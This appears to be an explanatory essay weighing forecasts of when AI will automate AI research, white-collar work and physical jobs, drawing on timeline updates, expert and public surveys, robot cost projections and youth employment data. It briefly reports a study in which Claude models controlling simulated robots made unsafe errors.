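By August the group was unsure which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It now prefers to start from uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, and to estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today, for example, successive doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Uplift is an effect on workers,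 so it is closer to the outcome than a test score is, though the estimates often come from the workers' own reports.

In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made two main claims:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI.
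- There is a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028.

The other claim covers much more work than the one about a Superhuman AI Researcher. The post describes the AI in this broader claim in two ways, as able to automate all white-collar work and as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Roofing is a task but not white-collar work, so quoting only "virtually all tasks" could give the impression that the group expects robots to do roofing by 2028.

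Most of the evidence in the post is about AI research, and the most important piece is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the versions of their model that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

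This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns actual progress at a company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a conflicting result in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

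Extending a forecast from AI research to all white-collar work also requires assuming that automated researchers would quickly build AI that can do every other office job. They might, but an AI researcher can often tell within hours whether an experiment worked, and there may be much less feedback to learn from when the job is to keep a difficult client happy for three years.

### How the event changes the date

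By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a cognitive AGI has to pass a list of mental tests. AI that automates remote work has to finish whole projects for employers and needs knowledge of how their offices run. Automating every occupation also requires robots that cost less than human workers. These three milestones may not happen in that order, and a forecast of one doesn't predict the others.

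In 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts were a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

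An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference. Perhaps people think of something like writing an essay when they read "task" and of a surgeon or a plumber when they read "occupation". Experts' answers depended more on the wording than on anything they could have learned from a benchmark. The answers were also unstable, since the date for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

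The table lists some of these forecasts. They come from different people at different times, so differences in the event being forecast explain only part of the spread.

| What AI or machines would be able to do | Source | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| All white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
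| Replace an AI company's programmers | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| Three tasks from one researcher's job | Epoch AI, February 2026 | Even odds for each by early 2029 |
| Every task, more cheaply than people | Grace and co-authors, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 |
| Every occupation, more cheaply than people | Grace and co-authors, 2023 | Even odds by 2116 |

Ho, whose three tasks appear in the table, doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do them, because he expects the bottleneck to move to other work. For example, if Claude prepared better questions for an Epoch AI podcast than the staff did, the hard part would be asking a good follow-up during the conversation. Ho thinks forecasters who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI can do it will tend to pick dates that are too early.

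A newer survey suggests that people's jobs affect their expectations too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. By 2030, 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their present job by then.

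Anthropic's staff may know more about what is coming, and they also have a financial interest in it. But the two groups' answers differ far more on their own jobs than on Nobel-level discoveries, perhaps partly because their jobs differ. Almost everyone at Anthropic works on a computer. A nurse and an AI engineer who agreed completely about the technology should still give different answers about their own work.

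### How far physical automation will lag

A forecast that AI will do all white-collar work within a few years leaves open how long physical work would take to follow. One view is that it would follow quickly because very capable AI could design better robots, generate the data to train them, and instruct people doing physical tasks in the meantime.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that developers already have a general method. They can pay enough people to let themselves be recorded doing a job, then add the recordings to the next round of training. He says that he has yet to hear a good reason why AI could never do some particular thing that people can, and that a great deal of money is now going into robotics. Recent results give this some support. As Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, point out, general-purpose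 models that nobody built for robotics can now control robots, and GPT-6 Astra has beaten specialised models at handling objects.

The argument gives more reason to think that physical automation is possible than that it will happen fast. A video of a plumber shows where the wrench went but not how hard the plumber pulled, so the recordings would need sensors as well as cameras. Having AI direct human workers would avoid the need for robots and could happen sooner. Epoch AI suggests testing whether AI can guide a less-skilled technician in repairing a broken factory machine. In August, it judged that this didn't seem within reach yet. Even if it worked, the factory would still be paying a technician, so the main effect might be on skilled technicians' pay.

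The opposing view is that machines, workplaces and institutions change slowly however capable the software is. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on cost. It finds that robots can already do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. The tasks they can do make up 34% of all working hours. Nursing and general repair are among the jobs where robots can do little even in highly controlled surroundings. Robots are cheaper than people for 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

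The 40 years depend almost entirely on the price trend. Prices fall by about 3% a year in this projection, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Over 40 years that makes a robot about 70% cheaper:

$$0.97^{40} \approx 0.30$$

If AI-designed robots and factories made prices fall by 10% a year instead, the same reduction would take less than 12 years, and at 20% a year it would take between five and six years. Robots that work faster or need less supervision would also cost less per task at the same purchase price. The projection is therefore good evidence that robots are expensive now, but weak evidence against the view that AI will make costs fall faster than they have so far.

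Manufacturers would also need time to build the robots. The 34% of working hours that robots can technically do is roughly the work of 54 million Americans. Suppose one robot replaces one worker, and factories make 100,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year. They would need a little over nine years to make 54 million. If output doubled every six months, they would need a little over five. A new language model can reach every customer within days, so robots seem certain to spread more slowly, even on optimistic assumptions.

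Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but still faced ordinary limits on adoption. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these limits as fixed, and they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

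Unreliability could slow the adoption of robots in particular. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, once as written questions and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But a regulator deciding whether to allow robots in nurseries would have good reason to ignore the models' written answers.

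Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a minister who predicted in 2005 that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020. But those forecasters weren't expecting help from anything like current AI, so their record is only a moderate reason to expect today's forecasters to be wrong.

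Evidence from the next few years should help show which of these views is right. If the lag is short, robot prices should fall much faster than the old rate of 3% a year, and novices with an AI adviser should start to repair machines about as well as trained technicians. The share of tasks for which robots are cheaper should also rise quickly. On Anthropic's figures, a 20% fall in prices would raise that share only to 0.8%, and at the old rate such a fall would take seven years. If the lag is long, robots will keep getting better in demonstrations while most customers use them in warehouses and factories with a person nearby. Buyers would blame installation, insurance or permits more often than the robots' abilities.

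### Checking one forecast: half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He didn't derive this from a single benchmark. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss the forecast, they cite the coding benchmark SWE-bench as background. AI solved 4.4% of its problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It takes at least five inferences to get from that score to Amodei's forecast.

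The argument requires the score to represent work that an employer would accept. METR's study of project maintainers suggests that the score overstated the share of acceptable work by about a factor of two in 2025, so a score of 71.7% might mean that about 36% of the fixes were good enough to use. Models have improved so much since then that this requirement is no longer the weakest part of the argument.

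Progress in coding also has to carry over to other office work. The strong correlations between benchmarks are some evidence that it does, but progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A junior lawyer's or marketer's work probably falls somewhere between tasks a program can check and designing evaluations.

AI also has to do enough of each job for a firm to manage with fewer juniors. A firm can cut a team from four juniors to two without automating everything that any of them does, because the two who remain can take over the tasks that AI can't do, at least if they are in the same place and have the time. McCrory's finding that there is no occupation in which Claude does every task therefore matters less here than it may seem.

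Junior jobs are cut only if firms choose to cut them, and there is direct evidence about those choices. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than they used to. By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produce, and hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement, which favours experienced applicants. But Anthropic and the customers who agree to be interviewed by it are likely to be further along in adopting AI than most firms.

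Finally, the cuts have to add up to half of the jobs across the economy. Reduced hiring could do this without any layoffs. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so if firms halved their hiring of young people permanently, the number employed would roughly halve in that time. The 16% relative fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is in the right direction, and it remained after they checked for several other causes. According to 新智元, McCrory thinks there isn't enough evidence to attribute all of it to AI, because American hiring has slowed sharply since 2022 and a slowdown always affects people at the start of their careers first.

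Employment is falling far more slowly than it would have to for the forecast to come true. In the Stanford lab's payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has been shrinking by 3.8% a year. If that continues until May 2030, it will be about 18% lower than when Amodei made his prediction. To be 50% lower by then, it would have to shrink by about 15% a year from April 2026, four times as fast as before. At that faster rate, employment in this group would be about 25% below its November 2022 level by April 2027, compared with about 16% below at the recent rate.
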